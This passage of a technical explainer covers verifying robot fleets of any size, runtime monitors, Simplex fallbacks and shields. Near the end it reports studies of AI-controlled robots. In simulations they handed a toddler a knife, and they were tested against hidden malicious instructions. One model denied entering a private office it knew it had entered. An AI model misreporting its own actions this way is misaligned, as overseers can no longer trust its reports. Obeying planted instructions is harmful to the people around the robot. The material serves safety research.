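If each robot has finitely many states, a model checker can determine whether a fleet of a given size meets its specification. But the operator wants one answer that covers all sizes, and Apt and Kozen (1986) proved in *Limits for automatic verification of finite-state concurrent systems* that no algorithm can always give one.

The dispatcher with two parking bays shows why. If it has a fleet of *n* robots, all starting outside the bays, and gives up when it needs one more, the model becomes finite. Each step of the two-counter machine it simulates parks at most one robot, so if the machine halts after 1,000 steps, 1,000 robots are enough for the dispatcher to finish, but if the machine never halts, no fleet is large enough. "For every fleet size, the dispatcher never finishes" is therefore true exactly when the machine runs forever, which no algorithm can decide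 for every machine.

Checking one size after another will eventually find any violation. But if the first 50 sizes pass, the 51st may still fail, just as the deadlock at the crossing appears only with a fourth robot.

The answer depends heavily on how the robots coordinate. Bloem, Jacobs and colleagues, in *Decidability in Parameterized Verification*, survey the main cases for robots that all run the same finite-state program:

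| How the robots coordinate | Safety for every size | Liveness for every size |
|---|---|---|
| Two robots at a time agree on a step | Decidable | Decidable |
| One robot broadcasts and all others hear it | Decidable | Undecidable |
| Robots in a one-way ring pass on a token | Decidable | Decidable |
| The same, but the token carries data | Undecidable | Undecidable |

### Cutoffs

Many of the positive results rely on a cutoff, a fleet size beyond which no further checks are needed. For the ring with a plain token, the cutoff is between 2 and 5 robots, depending on the requirement but not on the robots' program.

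Suppose the operator removes the gate and the robots watch the passage themselves. Each robot is away, waiting or crossing, and it may start crossing only if no other robot is crossing. *Analyzing Guarded Protocols* (Jacobs and Sakr, 2017) describes a cutoff that Allen Emerson and Vineet Kahlon found for such systems. If the system cannot deadlock, checking *k* + 1 robots is enough to verify a requirement about *k* robots. Exclusion is a requirement about two robots, so the cutoff is three. With three robots, a model checker reaches 20 of the 27 combinations of states: eight with no robot crossing and twelve with exactly one. Exclusion therefore holds for three robots and for any larger fleet.

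To see why, suppose that robots A and B were in the passage together in a fleet of a thousand, and that we delete the other 998 robots from the recording. A and B each entered on the condition that no other robot was crossing, and deleting robots cannot make that condition false. A and B could therefore have made the same moves alone, and the small check would have found the collision. Conversely, any collision in a small fleet can also happen in a large one, because the extra robots can stay away. The third robot matters for requirements such as progress, because a violation may be an execution in which A and B stand still forever while some other robot keeps moving.

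The model treats looking and entering as a single step. If a robot looks first and then drives in, the model needs a fourth state, "cleared", between waiting and crossing. Two robots can then both find the passage empty and both enter. Checking the model with two robots reveals this error. It can be fixed by letting a robot become cleared only if no other robot is cleared or crossing, which in practice requires a shared lock, or gate.

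Other systems have larger cutoffs. Suppose a robot may make certain moves only if some other robot is in a particular state, such as holding a door open. Emerson and Kahlon's cutoff is then the number of states in the robot's program plus two. A program with 100 states would require checking 102 robots, which have 10²⁰⁴ combinations of states. Jacobs and Sakr noticed that the cutoff depends on how many different conditions of this kind the program contains. If the 100-state program contains three, five robots are enough for a requirement about a single robot, which leaves ten billion combinations. If a program uses both kinds of condition, "some other robot is" and "no other robot is", the problem is undecidable again.

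Many systems have no cutoff. For example, if robots can end their shift only in pairs, a fleet of any size can finish exactly when it has an even number of robots. Horn and Sangnier (2020), in *Deciding the existence of cut-off in parameterized rendez-vous networks*, study whether every fleet from some size on can bring all its robots to their final state when robots act two at a time. An algorithm can decide this, but if one participant runs a different program from the rest, as a gate would, the computing time can grow faster than any fixed tower of exponentials.

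### Robots that join and leave

All these results assume that the fleet's size is unknown but fixed during each execution. *Formal Verification of Open Multi-Agent Systems* (Kouvaros, Lomuscio and colleagues, 2019) drops this assumption. Its model consists of identical agents and an environment, which in the warehouse would be the robots and the gate. At each step, either all the agents present act at once, a new agent joins, or any one agent leaves. A new agent starts in a fixed initial state with an identity that no agent has used before. The results also hold for any finite number of agent types, which a warehouse with several companies needs.

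A robot's next state depends on its own state and action, the environment's action, and the set of actions that the other robots perform. The set {wait, enter} shows that some robots wait and some enter, but not how many. Requirements start with "for all robots" and may not contain the operator "in the next step". Kouvaros and Lomuscio explain in *Automatic Verification of Parameterised Interleaved Multi-Agent Systems* (2013) that this operator can be used to count the robots, which would make verification undecidable even for fleets of constant size.

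Verification of open systems is undecidable even without that operator. The proof uses a *lossy counter machine*, whose counters may drop at any moment. In the warehouse, this is the dispatcher with two parking bays, except that an owner may withdraw a parked robot at any time. To add 1 to a counter, the dispatcher sends an unassigned robot into the bay, or waits for one to join if there is none. Richard Mayr had shown that no algorithm can decide whether such a machine always halts, whatever line and counter values it starts with. An algorithm that could verify every open system could also decide this question.

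"The machine always halts in the end" is a liveness property. The proof therefore shows that requirements like progress are undecidable in general, but it does not show this for exclusion.

### When only the set of actions matters

Kouvaros and colleagues found a class of open systems that an algorithm can always verify. In these systems, a robot's next state must not depend on whether another robot performs the same action as it does. A rule such as "if anybody reports a spill, slow down" meets this condition, because one report has the same effect as ten.

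Kouvaros and colleagues state that models of mutual exclusion cannot belong to this class. Suppose robots A and B are both waiting and try to enter in the same step. If A would succeed alone, the condition requires that it still succeed when B tries too. The same applies to B, so both enter, which mutual exclusion forbids.

The algorithm turns an open fleet into a fixed one by adding two states to each robot's program. A robot in the state *wait* has not joined yet, and one in the state *dead* has left for good. Every robot that will ever take part therefore exists from the start. An execution of the open system in which 37 robots join at various times corresponds to an execution of a fixed fleet of 37, and vice versa. The open system therefore meets a requirement if and only if the modified fixed system meets it for every fleet size. For this class, an earlier algorithm could already decide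 whether a fixed system meets a requirement for every size.

### A partial procedure for one action at a time

The second class that Kouvaros and colleagues study, interleaved systems, can express exclusion. In these systems, only one action happens at a time. Each action involves one robot alone, one robot and the environment, or all robots and the environment. When a robot receives permission from a gate, the action involves only that robot and the environment.

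The undecidability proof also applies to this class, so Kouvaros and colleagues offer a procedure that may end without an answer:

1. Add the two states and try existing incomplete methods for fixed fleets of any size.
2. If they fail, look for a cutoff for the original system, without joining and leaving.
3. If there is one, check that newcomers fit in. A newcomer's first action must be one that all robots perform together, and it must put the newcomer into the same state as the others.
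4. If they fit in, check the modified system for every size up to the cutoff. Otherwise, give no answer.

Step 3 is necessary because a system can lose its cutoff when robots join and leave. A warehouse would pass this step if all robots started each shift on a common signal and newcomers did nothing until the next signal. After that signal, a newcomer is indistinguishable from a robot that was there all along, so it cannot cause new behaviour. This argument does not apply if newcomers may start work mid-shift.

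### Two experiments and a vanished train

Kouvaros and colleagues built both procedures into a tool, MCMAS-OP, and tested it on two small examples, each with an unlimited number of agents. The tool's download page, Imperial College London's *Verifying Unbounded and Open Systems*, describes it as experimental.

In the first, robots drive along a track of length 4 with a position sensor that may be wrong by one unit. They are supposed to stop at position 2 or 3 and never reach 4. The tool needed 30 seconds and 199 megabytes to build a model with 1.49 million reachable states, and it proved all three requirements, including that every stopped robot is in the target region. That is a lot of states for four positions, so a realistic warehouse map could easily be too large for this method.

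The second example is almost the same as the passage. Trains go through a tunnel, and a traffic light turns red when a train enters and green when it comes out. The model had only 45 reachable states, and the tool built it in 2.3 milliseconds. The tool proved that two trains are never in the tunnel together. It also showed that a third requirement, that a red light always turns green again, is false. If a train leaves the system while inside the tunnel, it never performs the action "exit", and the light stays red forever. Exclusion still holds because removing a train can only lower the number of trains in the tunnel.

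The same thing happens in the passage if a robot breaks down halfway and staff lift it out through a side door, bypassing the exit sensor. The original invariant, that exactly one robot is crossing when the gate is taken, is then false. A weaker invariant still holds, that at most one robot is crossing when the gate is taken and none is crossing when it is free. Removing a robot preserves this condition, so the proof of exclusion still holds. The proof of progress fails because the sensor never registers the robot's departure, so the gate stays taken.

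A timer could restore progress if the robot has left the passage. A healthy robot needs at most 40 seconds to cross, so the gate could treat the passage as free after 60. But if the robot is still inside, the gate would let a second one in, so exclusion would depend on how quickly staff clear the passage. A sensor that detects whether the passage is empty avoids this trade-off, but verification then depends on an assumption about the sensor.

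Robots leaving the queue cause a similar problem. If the first robot in line has left the warehouse, the gate gives permission to an absent robot and waits for it to cross. When a robot doesn't use its permission, the gate therefore has to cancel it and confirm that the robot has received the cancellation before admitting another. Otherwise, a robot that was only slow could still act on the old permission.

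### Only finitely many newcomers

The reduction to fixed fleets assumes that in each execution agents eventually stop joining, though any finite number may join. Kouvaros and colleagues justify this assumption by pointing out that a physical system cannot have more participants than somebody has built.

For safety properties, the assumption costs nothing. A collision happens after finitely many steps, and only finitely many robots can have joined by then.

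Assuming that robots eventually stop arriving can make a proof of a liveness property nearly useless. Suppose a gate always lets the newest arrival cross first, and every robot crosses once and then leaves for good. Under that assumption, a waiting robot C provably gets its turn. But in a warehouse that receives new robots every week for twenty years, C may wait for twenty years. An operator should therefore ask whether a proof of progress still holds if arrivals never end. It does for a first-come, first-served queue, because newcomers join behind C.

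In *Finite Abstractions for the Verification of Epistemic Properties in Open Multi-Agent Systems*, Belardinelli, Grossi and Lomuscio instead assume a limit on the number of robots present at any one moment, which a warehouse can enforce. Infinitely many robots may still join over time. The model must also treat robots alike regardless of name. A finite model can then reuse the names of robots that have left, and it meets exactly the same requirements as the infinite one. For a limit of 20 robots and actions that each refer to at most one other robot, 60 names are enough, plus one for each robot the requirement mentions individually. Belardinelli and colleagues prove that such a finite model exists but leave open how to construct it.

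*Logic-based Specification and Verification of Homogeneous Dynamic Multi-agent Systems* (De Masellis and Goranko, 2021) shows that verification can be decidable even when the system's next state depends on how many robots perform each action and the robots present may change at every step. It is decidable because individual robots have no states of their own in which to store a counter. If a door opens when more robots request it than oppose it, the method can check, for example, whether seven robots under the operator's control can open it however up to five others behave. It cannot track a particular robot through the doorway.

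### Searching backwards from a collision

Exclusion is often easier to prove by working backward from a violation. *SMT-based Safety Verification of Parameterised Multi-Agent Systems* (Felli, Gianola and Montali, 2020) describes a tool that uses an SMT solver to calculate which situations could lead to a violation in one step, then two, and so on. The description of each situation includes only the few robots that matter, and any number of others may be present.

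For the gate, the search works backward from "two robots are crossing". One step earlier, the gate must have been free while one robot was crossing and another was waiting. The waiting robot may have been away before that. But the gate only becomes free when a crossing robot leaves, so just before it left, two robots must have been crossing, which is where the search started. The search therefore finds no new situations, and none of those it found is a starting state, in which the gate is free and nobody is crossing. This proves exclusion for every fleet size, without a cutoff.

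Felli and colleagues prove that the search always finishes if the robots' rules and the forbidden situation satisfy locality, a condition on their form. Their framework can also represent robots joining and leaving.

Departures can even make verification easier. If any robot may leave at any moment, a large fleet can always shrink to a smaller one and then do whatever the smaller one could do. A situation that is dangerous for three robots is therefore also dangerous for every larger fleet that contains those three. Safety is decidable in broadcast systems because of a similar property, so the same kind of search should also decide whether exclusion holds in open fleets of finite-state robots. This is compatible with the undecidability proof by Kouvaros and colleagues, which concerns liveness.

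### Links that change

So far we have assumed that every robot can notice what any other is doing. But real robots have radios with limited range, so a message reaches only the robots nearby. In 2010, Giorgio Delzanno, Arnaud Sangnier and Gianluigi Zavattaro asked whether a robot can reach a given state, such as an error, in some network of this kind, whatever the network's size and shape. They found that the question is undecidable if the links stay fixed, but decidable if the links may change at any time.

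Bloem and colleagues outline the proof for fixed links. The robots first run a protocol that switches off all but a leader and two chains of linked robots. The leader then runs the program of a two-counter machine, using the chains as its counters. Since the network can have any size, the chains can be as long as the program requires. The proof requires networks with arbitrarily long paths. If every robot communicates only with one base station, no path has more than two links, and the problem is decidable. It is also decidable if every robot receives messages from every other robot.

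If links can change at any time, no chain is reliable. A robot may drift out of range between two messages, and the leader cannot find out whether its counter is still complete. A short calculation then replaces the search through all networks:

1. List the robots' initial state.
2. Add every state that a robot can reach from a listed state by acting alone or by sending a message.
3. Add every state that a robot in a listed state reaches when it hears a message that a robot in some listed state can send.
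4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the list stops growing.

A robot can reach exactly the states on the final list. Building the list takes at most 50 rounds for a program with 50 states. The calculation does not need to track which robots are in range of each other, because the sender and the receiver can always come into range while every other robot is out of range. It also does not need to count robots, because a larger network can always include another robot in any listed state.

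Disorder makes proof easier because it stops the robots from building a reliable memory, which they would need to run arbitrary programs. Horn and Sangnier mention a related effect for programs that share memory. Checking their liveness is PSPACE-complete for a known number of programs but only in NP for an unknown number, because a search for a failure can add as many programs as it needs. Disorder does not always help, since lossy counters are also unreliable and it is still undecidable whether a machine that uses them always halts.

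The model with changing links is also an over-approximation of the model with fixed links, because links that may change can stay as they are. If no robot can reach the error state under arbitrary changes, none can reach it in any fixed network. But an error that is reachable under arbitrary changes is not always reachable in a fixed network, because it may require a robot to drop out of range when a real one would not.

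Disorder also makes some requirements impossible to meet. Suppose identical robots use only radio messages to decide who may enter the passage, and their protocol makes it possible for a robot to enter. Now take two copies of the fleet that never come into range of each other. Each copy can go through the same steps, which puts two robots in the passage, and no protocol can prevent this. The gate avoids the problem because there is only one gate and a robot may not enter until it has received permission. If a message is lost, the robot waits, so unreliable radio can hold robots up but can't let two in at once.

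### Networks that read the whole fleet

Robots with learned parts raise the same questions about size and links. A graph neural network takes a whole fleet as its input, with each robot as a node and each link as an edge. Each node has a list of numbers, such as the robot's position and speed. In every layer, each node adds up its neighbours' lists and passes the sum and its own list through a small ReLU network. The final output can be for one node, such as a speed for robot A, or for the whole graph, such as a congestion alarm for the warehouse.

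In *Fundamental Limits in Formal Verification of Message-Passing Neural Networks*, Sälzer and Lange (2022) proved that no algorithm can decide, for every network that computes one output for a whole graph, whether some graph produces a given output. This holds if the graphs may have any size, enough links per node and sufficiently detailed numbers attached to their nodes. For networks that compute an output for a single node, an algorithm exists if the number of neighbours per node has a limit.

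Limiting each robot's neighbours helps because information travels only one link per layer. With three layers and at most four neighbours per robot, the speed of robot A depends on at most 1 + 4 + 12 + 36 = 53 robots, including A itself. Up to 53 robots can be linked in only finitely many ways, and each way reduces the question to one about an ordinary ReLU network. If each robot listens to at most four others, an operator can therefore hope for a proof that no robot in a fleet of any size receives a command above 2 m/s. No general method can prove that a congestion alarm computed from the whole fleet never fails to sound. Both questions are decidable if the fleet has at most twenty robots. Sälzer and Lange left the cases in between open.

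These results concern a single decision. Over ten decisions, information can travel thirty links, and if each robot has four neighbours, as many as 4 × 10¹⁴ robots could in principle affect robot A. The question is still decidable for a fixed number of steps if the robots' motion is piecewise linear, but there are far too many cases to check one by one. A practical proof would have to rely on a contract, for example that every neighbour stays below 2 m/s whatever information it receives.

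### Swarms of neural agents

Verification of several robots with neural networks usually assumes a known number of robots. In *Formal Verification of Parameterised Neural-symbolic Multi-agent Systems*, Kouvaros, Botoeva and De Bonis-Campbell removed this assumption for swarms in which every agent has the same neural network for perception and a hand-written rule for choosing actions. They give a sound and complete procedure for verifying requirements that cover a fixed number of steps. Verifying requirements with no limit on the number of steps remains undecidable.

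One example is a colony that needs a guard. Guarding costs an agent one unit of health and resting restores one, but if nobody guards, everyone loses two. Agents start with two units. In a colony of two, if both agents guard in the first round, each has one unit left and is too weak to guard again. Both then rest, leaving the colony unguarded, and die. With more agents, others may still be healthy enough to take over. The verification procedure can also look for an *emergence threshold*, a swarm size at and above which a requirement always holds.

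Verification can cover any number of agents because each agent notices only which actions occur, not who performs them or how often. For example, the requirement might be that a particular robot does not run out of power within five steps, in a swarm with three possible actions. If this fails in a swarm of a million, we can remove all the other robots except one for each action that occurred at each step. This leaves at most 15 others (three actions over five steps), which together perform the same set of actions at each step as the full swarm did. The requirement then fails in a swarm of at most 16 too, so it is enough to check sizes up to 16.

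This simplification again makes it impossible to verify exclusion, since two robots that enter together look the same as one. The proof also applies to only one neural network. If a company updates the network in half of its robots, the swarm has two types of agent and needs a new proof.

### Eight drones that exchange predictions

The methods above settle a question in advance for every possible fleet. A fleet can also check itself as it moves, using only the robots present. Phillips, Tran and Bradley (2026) built such a system for eight drones in *Robust Safety Assurance for Robotic Swarms Using Decentralized Collision Verification*. In a survey of 330 recent papers on robot swarms, they found that only 8% included any outdoor experiments, and only 1% flew more than three drones outdoors.

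Every half second, each drone calculates a box that is meant to contain every position it could reach in the next four seconds. The calculation allows for errors of 1.5 metres in position and 1.5 m/s in speed. The drone broadcasts its box and compares it with the boxes it receives. If two boxes overlap, the drone brakes and hovers. No drone needs a count of the others, and a new drone only has to start broadcasting. This works because a collision involves two drones, so each additional drone adds only one comparison for each of the others.

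In the tests, the ground station ordered all the drones to fly to the same point. The system detected all 140 collisions that Phillips and colleagues tried to force, on average 3.2 seconds before they would have happened. Calculating a box took about five milliseconds. By that measure, a drone's small computer could keep up with almost 4,000 others.

The radio was much slower and less reliable. A message usually took 0.3 to 0.5 seconds to arrive, the slowest took almost 2.8, and on average only about 60% arrived. Phillips and colleagues argue that at least one of five messages has a 99% chance of getting through, since 1 − 0.4⁵ ≈ 0.99. This assumes that losses are independent, but all five messages may fail for the same reason if a drone flies behind a building or another transmitter blocks the channel.

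Their rule for how often to send messages also contains an error. Five messages must be sent, and the last must arrive, within the four seconds that the prediction covers. The transmission delay should therefore be subtracted from the four seconds, but the published formula adds it. For a delay of 2.8 seconds, the formula allows 1.7 seconds between messages, but the correct figure is 0.3. The drones sent a message every 0.5 seconds, which is often enough for typical delays but not for the longest ones. The corrected rule still leaves no time for braking.

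A simple motion model with no learned part computes the boxes by extending each drone's current motion into the future. If a neural network suddenly commands a sharp turn, the drone may leave the box it has just announced. Each warehouse robot could instead announce everywhere it could reach at up to 2 m/s, whatever its network commands. These boxes would be larger and would cause more unnecessary stops. The robots would still receive no messages from one that uses a different radio protocol, so the rule for a missing message matters as much as the calculation. The drones carry on if they hear nothing, while a robot at the gate stays where it is.

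## Checking and overriding robots while they run

The drones that exchange predictions each check the flight they are on, so they don't need a proof about every possible flight. A *monitor* is a program that watches a running system and reports whether it meets a requirement. It judges only the current execution, so it needs much less information than a model checker, which searches all possible executions for a fault. Bollig (2026), in *Runtime Verification*, points out that a monitor can work without a model of the system, so the warehouse operator can monitor robots whose software is secret.

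### Three verdicts

A monitor can check only the part of an execution that has happened so far. Andreas Bauer, Martin Leucker and Christian Schallhart therefore defined three verdicts for it. The monitor reports "met" if the requirement holds for every possible continuation of the execution, "violated" if it holds for none, and "unknown" otherwise. "Met" and "violated" are final, because further observation can only rule out continuations.

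For the passage, a monitor that sees every entry and exit but has no model of the robots can give these verdicts:

| Requirement | Can it report "met"? | Can it report "violated"? |
|---|---|---|
| Two robots are never inside together | No | Yes, when a second robot enters |
| Robot A eventually crosses | Yes, when A crosses | No |
| Every request is eventually granted | No | No |

In the last case, the gate may grant every request from now on, which satisfies the requirement, or leave some robot waiting forever, which violates it. Both outcomes remain possible however long the monitor runs, so its verdict is always "unknown". *Decentralized Runtime Verification for LTL Properties Using Global Clock* (2019) gives a similar example, a drone that must reach and leave its destination infinitely often.

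Pnueli and Aleksandr Zaks introduced the term *monitorable* for requirements that avoid this problem. A requirement is monitorable if every finite recording has some continuation after which the monitor can give a final verdict. All safety properties are monitorable, and so are all requirements that a finite recording can confirm, such as "A eventually crosses". So are some others, such as "A eventually crosses, or the warning light never goes out". Some researchers use narrower definitions. *Developing Theoretical Foundations for Runtime Enforcement* (2018) mentions one that admits only safety properties, and *The Infinite, in Finite Time* (2026) arranges several notions of monitorability in a hierarchy.

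A monitorable requirement may still never get a definite verdict. If the gate works correctly for twenty years, the monitor reports "unknown" for exclusion that whole time, and the operator learns only that no violation has happened yet.

A model of the system can let a monitor reach more verdicts. Suppose the model shows that a jammed gate never opens again and that no robot can get past it. If the gate jams while the passage is empty, the monitor can report exclusion as met, because no robot will ever enter again. If a robot is waiting when the gate jams, the monitor can also report that its request will never be granted. Both verdicts depend on the model being right.

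### Adding a deadline

The operator can replace "every request is eventually granted" with "every request is granted within 60 seconds". The monitor then times each request and reports a violation if 60 seconds pass before the robot gets permission. It still can't report that the requirement is met, since a later request may not be granted in time.

The deadline has to depend on how many robots are waiting. A crossing takes up to 40 seconds, so a robot with two others ahead of it may wait 80 seconds even when the gate is working correctly. A limit of 40 seconds for each robot ahead, plus 10 seconds for the gate to respond, would cause fewer false alarms.

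The monitor also needs its own clock signal, because Bollig's timed logic evaluates requirements only when an event occurs. If a robot breaks down and everything else stops, there may be no further event, and a monitor that reacts only to events would never report the missed deadline. With a signal every second, the monitor reports it at most one second late.

### Switching to a simple controller

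To prevent a safety violation such as a collision, a monitor has to intervene while the robot can still avoid it. In the 1990s, Lui Sha and colleagues developed an architecture for this called *Simplex*. A complex controller normally runs the system, and a simple, verified controller takes over when the complex one is about to create a situation that the simple one couldn't handle.

In the warehouse, the complex controller is the robot's neural network and the fallback is full braking. Suppose the monitor checks the distance *d* and speed *v* every 0.1 seconds, and the brakes take 0.2 seconds to act. If the monitor leaves the network in control now, 0.3 seconds may pass before the robot begins to slow down. In the worst case, the robot accelerates at 1 m/s² throughout that time. The monitor therefore leaves the network in control only if

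*d* > 0.3*v* + 0.045 + (*v* + 0.3)²/2

The first two terms on the right are the distance the robot may cover before the brakes act, and the last is its braking distance from the higher speed. At 1 m/s, the robot needs 1.19 metres. At its top speed of 2 m/s, it can't accelerate, so it needs 0.6 + 2 = 2.6 metres.

The proof is by induction over the checks. If the condition holds at one check, the fallback can start at the next and still stop the robot in time, whatever the network commands in between. At that next check, either the condition holds again and the network stays in control, or the fallback takes over with enough room to stop.

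An engineer who wants this guarantee has to prove three things:

- The fallback stops the robot in time from every state in which it may take over.
- The switching condition leaves enough room for anything the network could command before the next check.
- The monitor finishes each check within 0.1 seconds, even when the network is using the processor heavily, and its command always overrides the network's.

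None of this requires a proof about the network. Farrell and colleagues go further, saying that if a monitor restricts a robot to safe behaviour, only the monitor needs to be verified. That is true of the software that chooses the robot's actions, but the guarantee also depends on the brakes working and the distance being measured correctly. If the network and the monitor use the same camera and it misses a pallet, both will treat the way as clear. Giving the monitor a separate laser scanner makes this less likely.

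The same approach works for cars. *Integrated Rigorous Analysis in Cyber-Physical Systems Engineering* (Abraham, Hallerstede and colleagues) includes a talk by Fuyuki Ishikawa about a car that switches between a black-box AI controller and a conservative one. His group used the rules of Responsibility-Sensitive Safety and proved the design safe by refining a simple model step by step. Ishikawa added that the work covered only control, and that the newer difficulties are in perception.

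Braking alone doesn't guarantee progress. A bad network could drive the robot up to the limit, trigger the brakes and repeat this until the gate's queue fills the hall. The fallback could instead be a hand-written program that drives at 0.5 m/s and stops only for obstacles. If the robot is still in the passage after 40 seconds, this program takes over permanently. If no obstacles are in the way, it needs at most 40 seconds more to drive out, so the passage is free again after about 80 seconds even if the network is useless.

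### Shields

Simplex temporarily replaces the whole controller. A *shield*, which Roderick Bloem and colleagues introduced in 2015, checks each action and replaces only the unsafe ones.

A shield has to check further ahead than the next action. Suppose a model divides the floor into cells, and a robot can change its speed by at most one cell per step, up to a speed of 2. The robot is moving at speed 1, with two free cells between it and an obstacle, and its network commands speed 2. The robot would cross both free cells without a collision, but at the next step it could slow down only to 1, so it would hit the obstacle. The shield therefore replaces the command with speed 1.

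An algorithm can calculate such a shield for any finite model. It first marks every state in which a collision has happened. It then marks every state in which every action the robot could take might lead to a marked state, and repeats this second step until it finds no more. The shield allows only actions that are certain to avoid the marked states. In this example, the only other state the algorithm marks is speed 2 with no free cell ahead.

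Shields have a new use in robots that take commands from large language models. In *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots*, Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues (2026) tested five Claude models in everyday scenarios. The models nearly always behaved well in text, but they often misunderstood their surroundings when they controlled a simulated robot in the same situations. Haiku 5.5 brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 simulations. The scenarios were designed to provoke failures, so these results don't measure how often such failures would happen in ordinary use.

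Rodríguez and Sánchez (2026), in *SafeTap*, automatically construct a shield for a four-legged robot controlled by a language model. The shield's rules can include arithmetic on fixed-length binary numbers, so the engineer doesn't have to list the states individually. Yang, Raman and colleagues, in *Plug in the Safety Chip*, translate prohibitions for robots controlled by language models from English into temporal logic, and remove actions that would break them. Their method enforces the translated rule even if the translation is wrong.

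### Overrides tested on robots

In one example of an override measured on real machines, eight drones brake when their predicted positions overlap. The tests covered only one kind of conflict.

Huang (2026) tested LEASH, a system of overrides for robots controlled by general-purpose AI models. LEASH checks the whole task and each action, then checks again before anything irreversible. The tests covered 92 simulated tasks and 13 on physical robots, including dangerous requests, hazards that appeared partway through and malicious instructions hidden in the surroundings. Without the overrides, the six models tested generally had high rates of harm. LEASH reduced harm for all six, largely preserved their ability to complete tasks and added little delay.

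The checks in LEASH are made by an AI model that looks at the scene, so they are not shields in the strict sense, and there is no proven limit on how often they approve a harmful action. A verified shield gives a stronger guarantee for the passage, where a few numbers describe the danger. But nobody has defined the situations forbidden by "don't give a knife to a toddler" in a way that a shield could use, so an AI check may be the best available option for that rule.

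NVIDIA's OpenShell team discussed this subject in a note of 7 August 2026, *Can Formal Methods Govern AI-Generated Robot Actions?* Two of its later notes are about the permissions of AI agents in general. In *What we have learned applying formal methods to control AI agents*, Watson (2026) uses an SMT solver to reason about changes to these permissions. In *Cedar as the policy language in OpenShell*, Raman (2026) explains that the team is adopting Cedar partly because comparing two Cedar policies is decidable. A warehouse operator could use such a comparison to prove that a robot's new rules permit nothing that the old ones prohibited. The proof wouldn't show that a permitted command is safe on a wet floor.

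### When there is no safe fallback

If a box falls half a metre ahead of a robot moving at 2 m/s, the robot hits it at about 1.95 m/s even if the brakes act after 0.2 seconds. A shield can then at best choose the least harmful action, and the operator has to define "least harmful".

Stopping is dangerous for some robots. A drone falls if it switches off its motors, and a two-legged robot falls if it loses power in mid-step. A drone can hover instead, but only while its battery lasts, so its monitor has to send it to a landing site while it still has enough charge to get there.

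Leahy and colleagues give the example of a vehicle with worn brakes. A monitor can detect that the vehicle no longer slows down as fast as it should, but cannot determine whether it should brake earlier in future, stop altogether or drive only in less hazardous conditions. They consider the right fallback difficult to find and to verify.

Fallbacks that are safe separately can also be unsafe together. Suppose two robots from different companies approach a fallen pallet from opposite directions, and each has a fallback that swerves into the free lane beside it. Each company has proved its fallback safe assuming the lane stays free. If both robots swerve at once, each enters the lane that the other's proof assumed would stay free, and they collide.

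Even stopping can cause a conflict. Suppose one robot follows another at 2 m/s with a gap of 2.5 metres. Under the Responsibility-Sensitive Safety formula, 2.25 metres is enough if the front robot never brakes harder than 1 m/s². But if the front robot's fallback brakes at 2 m/s², the following robot needs 3.25 metres and may crash into it. The contracts between the companies therefore have to cover emergency behaviour as well as normal driving. The operator could require every robot to stop in its own lane, braking no harder than an agreed rate, and then verify that rule for the whole fleet.

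### What no single robot can tell

A monitor for a fleet often has to combine several incomplete views. An abstract example from Bollig can be applied to a robot in a passage with a sensor at each end. Suppose a working robot would leave by one end or the other within 40 seconds. If the left sensor hasn't recorded it leaving by then, the robot has either left on the right or broken down inside. The right sensor's record is ambiguous in the same way. If the robot has broken down, neither record proves it alone, but the two together do.

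The sensors therefore have to share their records and report even when nothing has come out. If they report only departures, a lost message looks the same as a breakdown.

The slowest radio message between the drones took almost 2.8 seconds, in which time a warehouse robot moving at 2 m/s travels about 5.6 metres. A central monitor with that delay can record a collision or find a blocked passage, but it can't reliably prevent a crash, so each robot needs its own override.

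Clock errors cause further uncertainty. Suppose robot A reports leaving the passage at noon and robot B reports entering it 0.05 seconds later. If each clock may be wrong by up to 0.1 seconds, B may have entered before A left. The monitor can't tell whether the robots were inside together, and waiting longer won't help. If B always reports entering more than 0.2 seconds after A reports leaving, the monitor can be certain that A left first.

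In another talk in the report by Abraham and colleagues, Borzoo Bonakdarpour recommends using ordinary clock synchronisation to limit such errors. He also suggests using the laws of motion to reduce the monitor's work. For example, if a robot can move at most 4 metres in two seconds and was 10 metres from the passage two seconds ago, it can't have reached the passage yet, so the monitor can ignore it for now.

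Some events have no meaningful order, such as one robot starting to charge in the north hall while another parks in the south hall. *A Note on Runtime Verification of Concurrent Systems* (2025) constructs monitors whose verdict doesn't depend on the order in which such events are recorded. In the worst case, the size of these monitors grows faster than any fixed tower of exponentials in the length of the requirement, while ordinary monitors are at most doubly exponential. A short requirement about one passage can still have a small monitor, so it makes sense to keep requirements local where possible.

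The robots' own reports may also be false. In 62 of 100 simulations of one scenario studied by Bhamidipaty and colleagues, Fable 5.1 denied having entered a private office, although it knew or suspected that it had. A new robot with an unknown radio protocol sends no report. To enforce exclusion, the operator should therefore rely on fixed sensors in the passage that detect any robot, whoever owns it.

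### Checking the assumptions

Monitors can also check the conditions that a proof depends on. The proof that robots stop in time assumes that their brakes slow them by at least 1 m/s². A robot can check this by measuring its deceleration every time it brakes. If it measures only 0.5 m/s², the proof no longer applies, but the robot can limit its speed to 1.45 m/s. It then travels 0.29 metres before the brakes act and about 2.1 metres while braking, which keeps it within the original 2.4 metres.

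The monitor has to detect a fault before it causes harm. Worn brakes have no visible effect while a robot drives at constant speed, so an hour of normal driving may provide no evidence about them. A short brake test before each crossing limits how long the fault can stay hidden. Bollig shows that, for finite models, an algorithm can efficiently check whether an observer will always be able to detect a hidden fault within a given number of steps. The operator can therefore check in advance whether the chosen sensors are sufficient.

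A monitored assumption can also let robots work faster. NVIDIA's *Robotics Safety* describes a loading area where fixed cameras look for people, and robots drive at full speed only when nobody is there. In the warehouse, a robot at 2 m/s has to detect an approaching person from 6.75 metres away. At 1 m/s, 3.25 metres is enough, because the robot travels 1 metre in the 1.5 seconds it needs to stop, while the person covers 2.25 metres. The operator could set the lower speed whenever the cameras detect a person or something blocks their view.

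Leahy and colleagues note that neither ordinary monitoring nor methods for detecting unusual inputs are designed to distinguish a robot outside its operating envelope, the conditions it was designed for, from one whose model describes that envelope wrongly. One partial solution is to compare the model's predictions with what happens, as well as checking its assumptions:

| Floor sensor | Measured braking | Conclusion |
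|---|---|---|
| Dry | At least 1 m/s² | The observations fit the model |
| Wet | Less than 1 m/s² | The robot is outside its envelope |
| Dry | Less than 1 m/s² | The model is wrong, or a sensor or the brakes are faulty |

A robot outside its envelope can slow down until the floor is dry again. But if the model used in its proof is wrong, the problem will remain after the floor dries, and it may affect every robot verified with the same model.

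The comparison works only where a wrong prediction can be detected in time. If reflective film hides a pallet from the scanner and no other kind of sensor detects it first, the first sign of the error may be the robot's bumper touching the pallet.

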